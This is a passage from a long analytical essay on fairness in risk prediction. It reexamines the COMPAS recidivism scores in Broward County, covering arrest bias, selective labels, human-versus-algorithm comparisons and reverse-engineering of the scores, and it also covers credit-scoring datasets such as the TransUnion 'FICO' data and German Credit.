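The gap in false negative rates widens in the first case, and the gap in false positive rates widens in the second. Predictive parity fails in both, and this time the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged are more likely to have reoffended than the Black defendants it flagged. This happens because COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk category. If the two groups really reoffend at the same rate, that difference has to come from mistakes. Equal base rates make it possible for a score to meet every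 criterion, but don't guarantee that it will.

Fogliato and colleagues also prove that either the true false negative rate for white defendants is at least the recorded 48%, or their true false positive rate is no higher than the recorded 23%, or both. This holds however many hidden recidivists there are among white defendants, and whatever their scores. If all the hidden recidivists are white, at least one of ProPublica's two gaps is therefore as large as it reported or larger.

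Arrest data can mislead in the other direction too. The researchers built a score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 of them. The score appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Yet if only 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, it could have been perfectly fair as a predictor of crime. A developer who adjusted it to match the arrest records would then be lowering white offenders' scores without justification.

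### Are arrests for violence more trustworthy?

Researchers usually answer these worries, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did, by predicting arrests for violence, where police have less discretion and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report. But a match on average doesn't mean that every offender is equally likely to be arrested. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share that led to an arrest.

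| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested white offenders more often, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so the statewide gap was 20 points. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

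The researchers suggest two reasons why police forces that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Most violence happens within racial groups, so Black offenders' victims are usually Black, and police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims. Alternatively, residents who distrust the police, often with cause, may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. A regression with many details of each incident didn't settle the question either, because the estimated effect of the offender's race varied in size and even direction with the victim's race, the offender's age and the police agency.

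These are incidents that police knew about and for which someone recorded the offender's race. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the Broward data come from a single county, so contrasts like the one between Memphis and Nashville should matter less there than in a score built for a whole state. But Fogliato and colleagues show that arrests for violence are not the neutral measure that many validation studies assume. The type of crime alone can distort a score, because police make an arrest in about a quarter of reported rapes and well over half of reported aggravated assaults. A tool trained on arrests will therefore tend to rate a person likely to commit rape as safer than an equally dangerous person likely to commit assault.

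The direction of the bias in the Broward data is hard to guess because ProPublica's general measure combines drug offences, where the offenders missing from the data are probably more often white, with assaults, where they may more often be Black. Nobody has measured the net effect in the county.

### People the court did not release

Courts also see outcomes only for the people they release, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Judges base these decisions partly on information missing from the data, such as how the defendant behaves or whether family members attend the hearing.

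This can distort a test of fairness. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have a score of 8. In each group, 50 have a steady home life and a 40% risk of a new arrest, and the other 50 have an 80% risk. The data don't record home life. The score is perfectly calibrated, because the average risk is 60% for both races. Now suppose judges release everyone with a steady home life and 30 of the other white defendants, but none of the other Black defendants. Of the 50 Black defendants released, 20 have a new arrest, or 40%. Of the 80 white defendants released, 44 do, or 55%. An analyst would conclude that the score exaggerates the risk of Black defendants, when the difference actually arose because judges treated them more harshly. With different numbers, the same process could hide a real flaw in the score.

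Statisticians can correct for missing outcomes if released and detained people with the same recorded facts are alike, but this assumption fails when judges know more than the file contains. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The correction also requires that everyone had some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because some defendants look so dangerous that no judge releases them, and the known outcomes therefore include no one like them. Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, but the Broward files don't identify the judge. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers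 with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for a score's fairness and accuracy, rather than a single figure, for cases where judges see more than the records show.

The problem is probably milder in Broward than in a study of missed court dates. ProPublica counted two years of freedom, so a defendant who spent three months in jail before trial and then went home still has an outcome. In Barenstein's plot of people with no new arrest, roughly 90% of those scored before mid-January 2014 had spent two years free by the time the records ended. The other 10% had spent longer locked up and may well have had higher scores. If so, the actual false positive rates are somewhat higher than the published ones, and the published tables don't show whether the increase would be the same for both races.

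Longer detention can also influence whether defendants reoffend. Bo Cowgill, whom Barenstein cites, found this effect when he used the same Broward data to study how scores affect bail decisions. Some of the link between high scores and new arrests may therefore result from how courts responded to the scores.

### Which findings from 2016 survive?

Barenstein's correction leaves ProPublica's gap in error rates intact as a finding about arrests, and the gap is also hard to explain away as a finding about crime. If the police mainly missed white offenders, at least one of the two gaps, in false positives or in false negatives, is as large as reported. If they mainly missed Black offenders, some of the Black defendants whom COMPAS seemed to flag wrongly had in fact reoffended. But the Black false positive rate would fall to the white rate of 23% only if about 790 of the 1,795 Black defendants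 with no new arrest had reoffended without being caught, assuming that they scored like the Black defendants who were arrested again. Police would then have missed nearly three in ten Black reoffenders while catching every white one. They probably did miss some Black reoffenders, but it is hard to believe that they missed so many.

The corrected counts do not support ProPublica's secondary argument, that COMPAS overpredicted re-offending by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white defendants. Among white defendants, 32% had higher-risk scores and 30% had new arrests, so the apparent underprediction came from a data error. Among Black defendants, the correction widens the difference, to 57% with higher-risk scores and 43% with new arrests. The comparison was already weak before the correction.

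Northpointe's claim of predictive parity still holds in a weaker form, with values of 55% and 49%. The claim that a given score means the same thing for both races depends much more on treating arrest as offending. A modest racial difference in the chance of arrest would make it false, and the evidence on drugs and on violence points in opposite directions. I therefore trust the claim that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for arrests in Broward County more than any claim about whether it was calibrated for crime.

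Better evidence would have to come from outside the justice system's records. Bao and colleagues note that researchers in other fields survey people about their own offending, which gives a more accurate measure of violence and crime. The Broward data include no such survey.

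## What do the COMPAS scores measure, and how well do they predict?

Even if arrests are an acceptable measure of re-offending and label bias does no harm, COMPAS is only a moderately good predictor. With ProPublica's threshold, its accuracy in the original file was 65%, compared with 55% for predicting that nobody would be arrested.

Barenstein's correction shrinks COMPAS's lead over predicting no arrest for everyone from 753 people to 130. Without the 998 extra people, 3,963 of the remaining 6,216 had no new arrest, so predicting no arrest for everyone is correct 63.8% of the time. COMPAS is correct for 4,093 people, or 65.8%.

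The score still has some use, because it helps a judge tell defendants apart, which the blanket guess can't do. In the corrected data, 24% of people with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 52% of people with higher scores. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.70, slightly below the typical 0.74 reported in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of recidivism models. The review also found that simple statistical models did about as well as complex ones. Its typical accuracy of 81% isn't comparable with COMPAS's 65%, because accuracy depends heavily on the base rate.

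### Could untrained people do as well?

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with people's in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

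The volunteers' average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to Lin, Jung and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020). Criminal Legal News gives 67% for the volunteers. The higher figure appears to come from pooling the answers of everyone who judged the same defendant, which cancels some individual mistakes. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was neither more accurate nor fairer than people with little or no expertise. They also found that a statistical model using only age and the number of previous convictions could match COMPAS. Coston (2026) cites this and several similar results in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*.

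In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the paper wrongly treated all 137 questionnaire items as inputs to the risk score. This is correct, but a formula with about 25 inputs still ought to predict better than one with two. The company also complained that the paper had no independent sample for validation. That could matter for the two-factor model, which the researchers fitted to Broward data, but it hardly undermines the volunteers' results.

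Lin and colleagues raised a better objection, that the experiment made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions included only a few strong predictors, and immediate feedback taught the volunteers how often defendants reoffended. Judges read long files and may never learn what happened to the people they released.

To test this, the researchers collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, using four sets of records. Two sets came from Broward County, one with any new arrest as the outcome (a base rate of 48%) and one with arrest for violence (11%). The others came from two states that use a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and had base rates of 29% and 9%. Only some participants got feedback. For the LSI-R records, some participants saw ten more facts about each person, on topics such as work, education and drinking.

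On the original task, people were right 62% of the time without feedback and 64% with it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own statistical model. When predicting violent re-arrest, people were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% with it, compared with 89% for both COMPAS and the model. Participants overestimated the risk, even though they were repeatedly told in the instructions how rare violent re-arrest was.

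COMPAS's advantage over people in predicting violence is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will be arrested for violence is also right 89% of the time. People did badly mainly because they predicted violence too often. A better comparison is how well each ranked defendants by risk, regardless of the level of risk stated. The table shows the share of all reoffenders who were in the riskier half of each ranking, when people had the extra facts but no feedback. Random ranking would give 50%.

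| Who ranked the defendants | 9% base rate | 29% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Researchers' statistical model | 80% | 66% |

With only the short descriptions, participants ranked people about as well as the tools by this measure. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but did little to improve the participants'. So Dressel and Farid's result seems to hold when age and criminal history contain most of the useful information, as they do in the public Broward files, and to fail when a prediction has to combine many weaker predictors. Neither experiment tested judges, who have experience that online volunteers lack but also see much irrelevant material.

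### Reconstructing a secret formula

If two facts predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, it is natural to ask what the rest of the questionnaire adds. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to find out by working backwards from the raw scores. They started from the equation in Northpointe's guide, which for the violent recidivism score is

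score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The weights are secret, and the researchers had none of the defendants' answers about work, education or drug use. But they noticed that everything in the equation except the two ages can only raise the score. Among defendants aged 30, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with a first arrest at 30 and no points for anything else. Plotting every defendant's score against age and tracing the lower edge of the plotted data should show how the score depends on age alone.

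That edge is clearly curved, but it would be a straight line if the published equation were exact. For the general recidivism score, each extra year of age lowers the edge by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. Ten years in early adulthood therefore lower it by 0.56, almost the width of the "medium" band in Northpointe's composite norm sample. The violence score falls even faster for the youngest defendants, by 0.205 a year until about age 22.

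This method assumes that COMPAS adds up separate contributions from each input, that no input other than the ages lowers the score, and that at nearly every age the data include someone with the minimum on everything else. The researchers could check the last assumption for criminal history but not for the missing questionnaire answers. If no 60-year-old in the data had the minimum score for work and education, for example, the edge would be too high at 60 and look more curved than it is. But the edge is smooth, and fewer than ten people fell noticeably below it, so the finding about age seems fairly reliable.

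Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict what was left. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it, and adding race barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

The numbers don't quite support "weak". In their linear model of the general score, adding race cut the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. If the model records race as Black or not Black, the drop in squared error is roughly the square of the average racial gap times the variance of the race variable, which can't exceed 0.25. The gap is then at least

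√((0.573² − 0.562²) / 0.25) ≈ 0.22.

This gap is over a third of the width of the medium band, or about the difference that being four years younger makes for someone in their twenties. A gap this large can exist alongside poor predictive power because scores vary so much within each race. It is too large to ignore, though the missing questionnaire answers could explain it.

### What was wrong with ProPublica's regression?

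Rudin and colleagues have a stronger case against the regression behind the "45 percent more likely" figure. Its three age bands are too broad for a score that falls so steeply with age among young defendants. The median Black defendant in Broward was 27 and the median white defendant 33. At 0.056 a year, that six-year gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.34 in the raw score. Where Black defendants are younger than white defendants in the same band, the regression's estimate of the effect of race will include some of the effect of age.

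This makes ProPublica's estimate unreliable and probably too high, but doesn't show that it should have been zero. When the researchers repeated ProPublica's regression on their own version of the data, they also found a large coefficient for race. They argued that the regression's age bands made this coefficient untrustworthy, but did not publish the same regression with a better age term.

The researchers also examined the error rates. A rule that predicts re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, has a false positive rate about 10 points higher for Black defendants and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are roughly half the size of those ProPublica found in COMPAS. Another rule they cite, which uses only age and prior offences, has gaps as large as those in COMPAS. Gaps of the size ProPublica found can therefore arise without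 secret inputs. This doesn't settle whether a court should jail people for being young, which the researchers think is much easier to debate when the rule is public.

### Errors nobody can check

The paper mainly criticized the secrecy of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues listed people with long records and very low violence scores, including one person with 22 arrests, 40 charges and the lowest possible score of 1. Missing questionnaire answers can only add points, so they could explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low. Rudin's team suspected that someone had entered the wrong data. Some of these long records may also be among ProPublica's matching errors.

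They also warned that if clerks got 1% of the answers wrong, a form with over 100 questions could contain several errors for almost everyone. That slightly overstates the problem. With 137 questions, about 75% of forms would have at least one error. If 25 of the items are used in the general recidivism score, about 22% of those scores would be wrong, which is still a lot.

A defendant who finds such an error may be unable to do anything about it. Glenn Rodríguez noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down, and he couldn't show that it had changed his score because the formula was secret. Anyone with the correct facts can recalculate a score from a public formula, although typing errors can still do harm. In California, a mistyped criminal history in a simple scoring system contributed to the release of a man who killed a bystander while awaiting trial.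 The researchers add that public formulas based on age and criminal history predict about as well as COMPAS, so courts would lose no accuracy by switching.

### The company's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Equivant replied in the same journal. Mendoza had also co-written the company's 2016 answer to ProPublica. Jackson and Mendoza said that the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that the guide was not the right place to discuss how the software transforms variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the description was an equation. The two sides seem close to agreeing that COMPAS may well treat age non-linearly.

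Jackson and Mendoza's most damaging objection was that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. One arrest can lead to several charges, so counting charges made their measure of criminal history less precise. When they reran part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the score. Their original finding that criminal history matters little is therefore doubtful, and so is any conclusion about race that relies on having accounted for criminal history. Jackson and Mendoza also objected that even the tests without age included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of that variable and found none.

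On secrecy, the company said that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access" to the risk variables and scoring logic. That may help a probation department, but not a defendant like Eric Loomis. According to the rejoinder, the company also described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, and was trying to make the model public under a patent. If the formula is that ordinary, the reason for keeping it secret is less clear.

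### Does COMPAS predict more than youth?

Since age matters so much, COMPAS might do little more than identify young people. Coston tested this using discriminant validity, a concept from psychology. A depression questionnaire should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. Similarly, a recidivism score should predict re-arrest better than it predicts whether the defendant is under 25, or Black.

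The AUCs are close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. To test whether such differences are meaningful, Coston converted the COMPAS deciles into probabilities, separately for each outcome. Coston then gave each prediction a penalty called log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. A prediction of an 80% chance of re-arrest gets a penalty of 0.22 if the person is re-arrested and 1.61 if not. COMPAS passes the test if the penalties for re-arrest are reliably smaller than those for the other trait, such as being under 25.

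COMPAS failed the test for both age and race. The p-value for age was close to 1. For race it was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 cut-off for two tests. Coston stresses that a failure is inconclusive, because the test limits the chance of wrongly passing a score but not the chance of wrongly failing one.

The age result is weaker evidence than a p-value near 1 suggests, because rare traits are easier to predict by this measure. Coston's figures imply that only about a fifth of the defendants were under 25. Predicting from the base rates alone would give an average loss of about 0.69 for re-arrest and 0.51 for being under 25, a difference of about 0.17. The difference with COMPAS was 0.14, so rarity can account for all of it. The same thing happened in Coston's data on law students, where a model meant to predict grades had a lower loss for high family income than for grades. Only 8% of applicants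 had high family income, and the model ranked applicants by income barely better than chance.

Race is a fairer comparison, because about half the people in the Broward file are Black and nearly half had a new arrest. COMPAS predicted re-arrest slightly better than it predicted race, but the formal result is fragile, because an appendix to the same paper reports a p-value near zero for what appears to be the same comparison, which would be a pass. Either way, the test assumes that re-arrest is an acceptable outcome measure and covers only people whom the court released.

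### Does race cause the higher scores?

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) examines whether a defendant's race causes a higher score, which neither a regression nor a comparison of AUCs can show. The researchers used a causal diagram, a map of which variables influence which. They simplified each variable to two values, such as Black or not, more than two prior offences or not, and a score above 5 or not. An algorithm searched for diagrams that fit the data, and the researchers used background knowledge to choose one. They then sampled many models consistent with that diagram and the data, allowing for unmeasured causes, and reported the range containing 95% of the results.

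They divide the racial gap into three parts. The direct effect is the effect of race itself on the score, and the indirect effect works through charges and prior offences. The third part, which they call spurious, comes from background factors that influence both race and the score, such as where someone was born. They estimate it at 23 to 28 percentage points.

In this diagram, race has no direct or indirect effect on the score, because no arrow leads from race to the score or to prior offences. Both effects are set to zero before the sampling starts, so the spurious part has to account for the entire raw gap of 25 points. The range therefore doesn't estimate how much being Black raises a person's score. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious part should still count as unfair, because something like a postcode can be used in a score to treat Black defendants worse. That is a reasonable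 moral position, but the range adds little to what the raw gap already showed.

The result therefore depends on whether the effects left out of the diagram are really absent. The paper's opening example includes an arrow from race to prior records, because a judge may treat the same conduct more strictly when the defendant is Black. If something similar happens in Broward County, part of the 25 points is an effect of race.

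## How did credit scoring become a test case for fairness research?

Researchers were looking for discrimination in loan records eight years before ProPublica wrote about COMPAS. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied how to detect discriminatory rules in past decisions and tried its approach on German Credit, a file of 1,000 bank loans from the 1970s. Other early papers used the same file, including one by Kamiran and Calders in 2009, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021).

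Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting protected attributes from the data doesn't guarantee fair decisions, because other knowledge can substitute for them. Suppose a bank refuses 90 of the 100 people who apply from one neighbourhood, and its records don't mention ethnicity. Someone who knows that 80 of the 100 belong to a minority can still work out that the bank refused at least 70 of those 80 (87.5%), since at most 20 of the refusals went to other applicants. The paper formalises this way of deriving discriminatory rules from harmless-looking ones and uses it to define redlining.

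### Where the "FICO" data come from

The best-known credit example uses American scores. In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affects minorities and other protected groups. Hardly anyone had researched this, because credit bureaus don't record race and federal law generally stops lenders from asking about it, except for mortgages. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), staff took a nationally representative sample of 301,536 people's records from the credit bureau TransUnion and matched them with personal details held by the Social Security Administration, which nobody had done before.

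The groups' scores turned out to be very different:

| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lowest tenth of scores | 8% | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| In the top half of scores | 55% | 58% | 31% | 15% |

Fairness researchers usually call these FICO scores. They are TransUnion's TransRisk scores, which come from a model that FICO created, according to *Demo*, a guide to the data from the fairness software package Responsibly. The public version has no individual records, only the distribution of scores in each racial group and the share of people at each score who did not default. Its counts by race add up to only 174,047 people, so papers that cite the full sample of 301,536 probably overstate how many people these figures are based on.

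### Five ways to set a cutoff

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as fairness criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also used these distributions to work out what different fairness rules would cost a lender, counting a serious delinquency on any account as a default.

The imaginary lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying. Hardt and colleagues chose this figure because it matches a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. If the lender gains 18 when a borrower with repayment probability p repays, and loses 82 when the borrower defaults, its average profit is

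18p − 82(1 − p) = 100p − 82,

which is zero when p = 0.82. One default wipes out the profit on about four and a half good loans.

| Rule | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% of people repay | 100% |
| Single cutoff | The score at which 82% of people repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
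| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates for whole groups | 69.8% |

The first rule is the harshest on Black applicants. The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers defaulted more often, on average, than other people with similar scores, so a lender allowed to use race to maximize profit would require a higher score from them. Using the single cutoff instead would reduce profit by only 0.7%.

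Demographic parity is expensive for lenders because the score distributions of white and Black people are so far apart. A lender that approved the top 60% of scores would accept 65% of white people and 22% of Black people. To accept 65% of Black people too, it would have to lower their cutoff into the second-lowest tenth of scores, where many borrowers default. The cheapest way to reach parity is to lower the cutoff for Black applicants and raise it for white applicants. The lender then turns away some white applicants who would have been profitable and accepts some Black applicants on whom it expects to lose money.

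Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay. Under the single cutoff, Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would. Closing this gap also requires a lower cutoff for Black applicants, but not as low as under demographic parity, because a smaller share of Black people would repay. Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs.

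Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because one cutoff per group isn't enough. Suppose the score predicts poorly in one group, so a lender that approves 80% of the people who would repay must also approve at least 30% of those who would default. In a second group, where the score predicts better, a single cutoff would approve 80% and 20%. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, so the lender has to approve more people who would default in the second group than it otherwise would. It can do this with two cutoffs, a strict one that approves 70% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, and a lax one that approves 90% and 50%. If it approves everyone above the strict cutoff and a random half of the people between the two, it approves 80% and 30%.

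In the TransUnion data, the score predicts best for white people. Equalized odds makes the lender treat them as if it knew less about them than it does, which is why it costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in such costs. Under a single cutoff, people in a badly predicted group are refused because the lender knows too little about them, and they can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money instead, and Hardt and colleagues hope it will respond by collecting better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel later questioned this hope.

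The profit figures are illustrations, not estimates of what fairness would cost a bank. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the higher rate because it makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see. The calculation also treats everyone with a credit record as an applicant and assumes the lender can only approve or refuse a loan, not charge riskier borrowers more. Every rule in the table except the single cutoff sets cutoffs by race, which US lenders generally may not do.

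### What the curves can't explain

The public data contain a score, a race and an outcome, and Hardt and colleagues proved that these three alone can't show whether a score is discriminatory. They described two imaginary scores. The first combines a relevant fact, such as a person's financial activity, with a stand-in for race, such as the languages spoken at home. The second uses only wealth, which directly determines whether people repay and happens to differ between races. Most people would find the first score more troubling, but the researchers chose the numbers so that score, race and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both cases. Any test that uses only these three must therefore give the same result for both scores.

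The Federal Reserve could go further because it had the full credit records. Its staff built their own scoring model and then re-estimated it using people of a single race. An item that had been useful mainly as a proxy for race should have lost most of its weight. Scores barely changed, so the staff concluded that the items in their model didn't serve as proxies for race to any substantive degree. When they repeated the test with age, scores did change, because length of credit history was partly a proxy for age.

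This is much better evidence about proxies than the public curves, although it concerns the staff's own model and not TransRisk. It doesn't explain why Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with the same score. The Federal Reserve lacked data on wealth and employment, but it found that Black borrowers seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores, and higher interest makes a loan harder to repay.

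### When extra loans lower a group's scores

The profit table shows what each rule costs the lender, but a rule that lowers the lender's profit doesn't necessarily help borrowers. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) tested the effect on borrowers in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using the same score distributions. A rule that makes a bank lend more to a group can leave that group worse off, because a loan that someone can't repay damages their credit score.

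Their model follows one round of lending. The average change in a group's score is the sum, over all scores, of

(share of the group with that score) × (share of them who get a loan) × (expected change in score for a borrower).

In their simulation, repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

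which is positive if p is above two thirds. The lender is more cautious. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a good loan, it makes money only when p is above 80%. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would benefit on average from a loan that the lender would rather not make, whereas someone with a 50% chance would on average be harmed.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender always lends first to those most likely to repay.

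| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the most profitable for the lender) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

A fairness rule that raised lending from 20% to 40% would help this group. At 60% the group would still gain, but less than without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 80% its average score would fall, which they call active harm. A lender that maximizes profit can't cause active harm in this model, because it always stops lending before the borrowers' break-even point.

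How much a rule changes lending depends partly on the size of the group. Under demographic parity, a lender can equalize approval rates by lending less to the larger group or more to the smaller one. If the disadvantaged group is small, bad loans to its members cost little compared with lost business in the larger group, so the lender mostly lends more to the smaller group. Small minorities are therefore the most exposed to this kind of harm.

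Equal opportunity can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose group A has 30 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 70 with a 5% chance, while group B has 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. The lender approves the people most likely to repay, who make up 30% of A and 50% of B, so A looks disadvantaged. But it approves 89% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 60% in B. The lender's cheapest way to equalize these shares is to cut its loans to A from 30 to about 20.

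On the TransUnion data, the result depended on how much the lender lost from a default. When a default cost four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as ordinary profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender was so cautious that none of the rules caused active harm.

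The direction of these results also depends on the 75 and 150 points, which are assumed, not measured. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, the borrowers' break-even point would fall to 50% and no loan in the table above would lower the average score. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, and the simulation leaves out how people use the money, such as buying a car to get to work. So Liu and colleagues have shown that a fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to help, but not that demographic parity would have harmed Black Americans in 2003. They also show that the case for such rules is stronger when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, since it then refuses people who would have benefited from a loan.

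They suggest dropping the comparison between groups and instead maximizing the disadvantaged group's gain directly, subject to a limit on the lender's losses. In the invented group of 100, that would mean lending to 40%, if the lender could afford it. But this requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, and the public score data contain no information about that. Later papers on delayed effects include *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026).

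### A thousand loans from the 1970s

German Credit has a row for each person, unlike the TransUnion data, so researchers can train a model on it. This helps explain why it is still one of the three datasets that fairness papers use most. MPI-SWS's *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides, compares it to Zachary's karate club, a tiny social network that many papers about networks use.

The loans come from a regional bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. Each record has 20 facts about the borrower and the loan, including savings, housing, job and whether the borrower had a landline telephone. The outcome is whether the borrower kept to the contract, and 700 of the 1,000 did.

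The file's 300 bad loans overstate how often the bank's loans went bad, because whoever assembled the file deliberately included far more bad loans than a random sample would contain. Suppose a model flags 60% of bad loans and 20% of good ones. In the file, it flags 180 bad loans and 140 good ones, so 56% of its warnings are correct. If only 5% of the bank's loans had gone bad, it would flag 30 bad loans and 190 good ones in every 1,000, and 14% of its warnings would be correct. This kind of sampling can leave error rates unchanged, but it distorts predictive values and accuracy. The file also has the selective labels problem, because it covers only loans that the bank granted.

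For decades, researchers also worked from a code table that was badly wrong. They downloaded the file from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, whose documentation mislabelled several variables. For example, it reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of a German bank's borrowers appeared to be German. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping published a report on the errors, and the archive added a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019).

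Many of the errors don't affect a model's predictions, because the model is trained on the codes, not their descriptions. They matter when someone interprets the model or uses a code to divide people into groups. The most serious error for fairness research concerns sex, which the file combines with marital status in a single variable. According to the old table, code 2 meant women who were married, divorced or separated. Grömping found that it also covers single men. Nothing else in the file separates the two groups, so no one can recover these borrowers' sex.

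A study that uses this variable to compare women with men therefore compares two mixed groups. Suppose a model approves women 10 percentage points less often than men, and half of the people with code 2 are single men, whom the model approves as often as other men. The measured gap would then be 5 points, or less if the other codes include some women. A fairness method could close the measured gap and still leave most of the real gap.

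The correction spread slowly. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey published soon afterwards, lists gender among the file's sensitive attributes and dates the loans to 1994. It may have been finished before the correction came out, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* cites studies from 2021 and 2022 that still extracted sex from the variable. It advises readers to treat such experiments as "noisy at best".

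Researchers still use German Credit to explore new ideas about lending. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) open *First-See-Then-Design* with an example from the dataset in which they weigh a lender's profit against the welfare of different groups of applicants. With a separate cutoff for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit if the aim was to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. If the aim was to remove every difference in welfare between groups, it kept less than 75%. As in the study by Hardt and colleagues, the profit a lender gives up for fairness depends heavily on how fairness is defined. That general argument doesn't depend on German Credit, but the percentages do, and it would be unwise to expect similar figures at a bank today.

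### How much can 300 test records show?

Even with a perfect code table, the file would be too small for most of the comparisons people make with it. Researchers usually train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. A test set of 300 records contains about 90 people whom the old table would class as female, of whom about 60 repaid. To check equal opportunity, a researcher needs the share of those 60 whom the model approves. If the true share is 80%, the margin of error is

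1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.10,

so the measured share could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The other estimates are no more precise. About 150 of the people classed as male in the same test set repaid, and the margin for the gap between the two groups is about 12 points, so a researcher who finds a gap of 8 points can't be confident that there is a real gap. Checking equalized odds also requires estimating the share of defaulters whom the model approves. Only about 30 people classed as female defaulted, so the margin for their share is up to 18 points.

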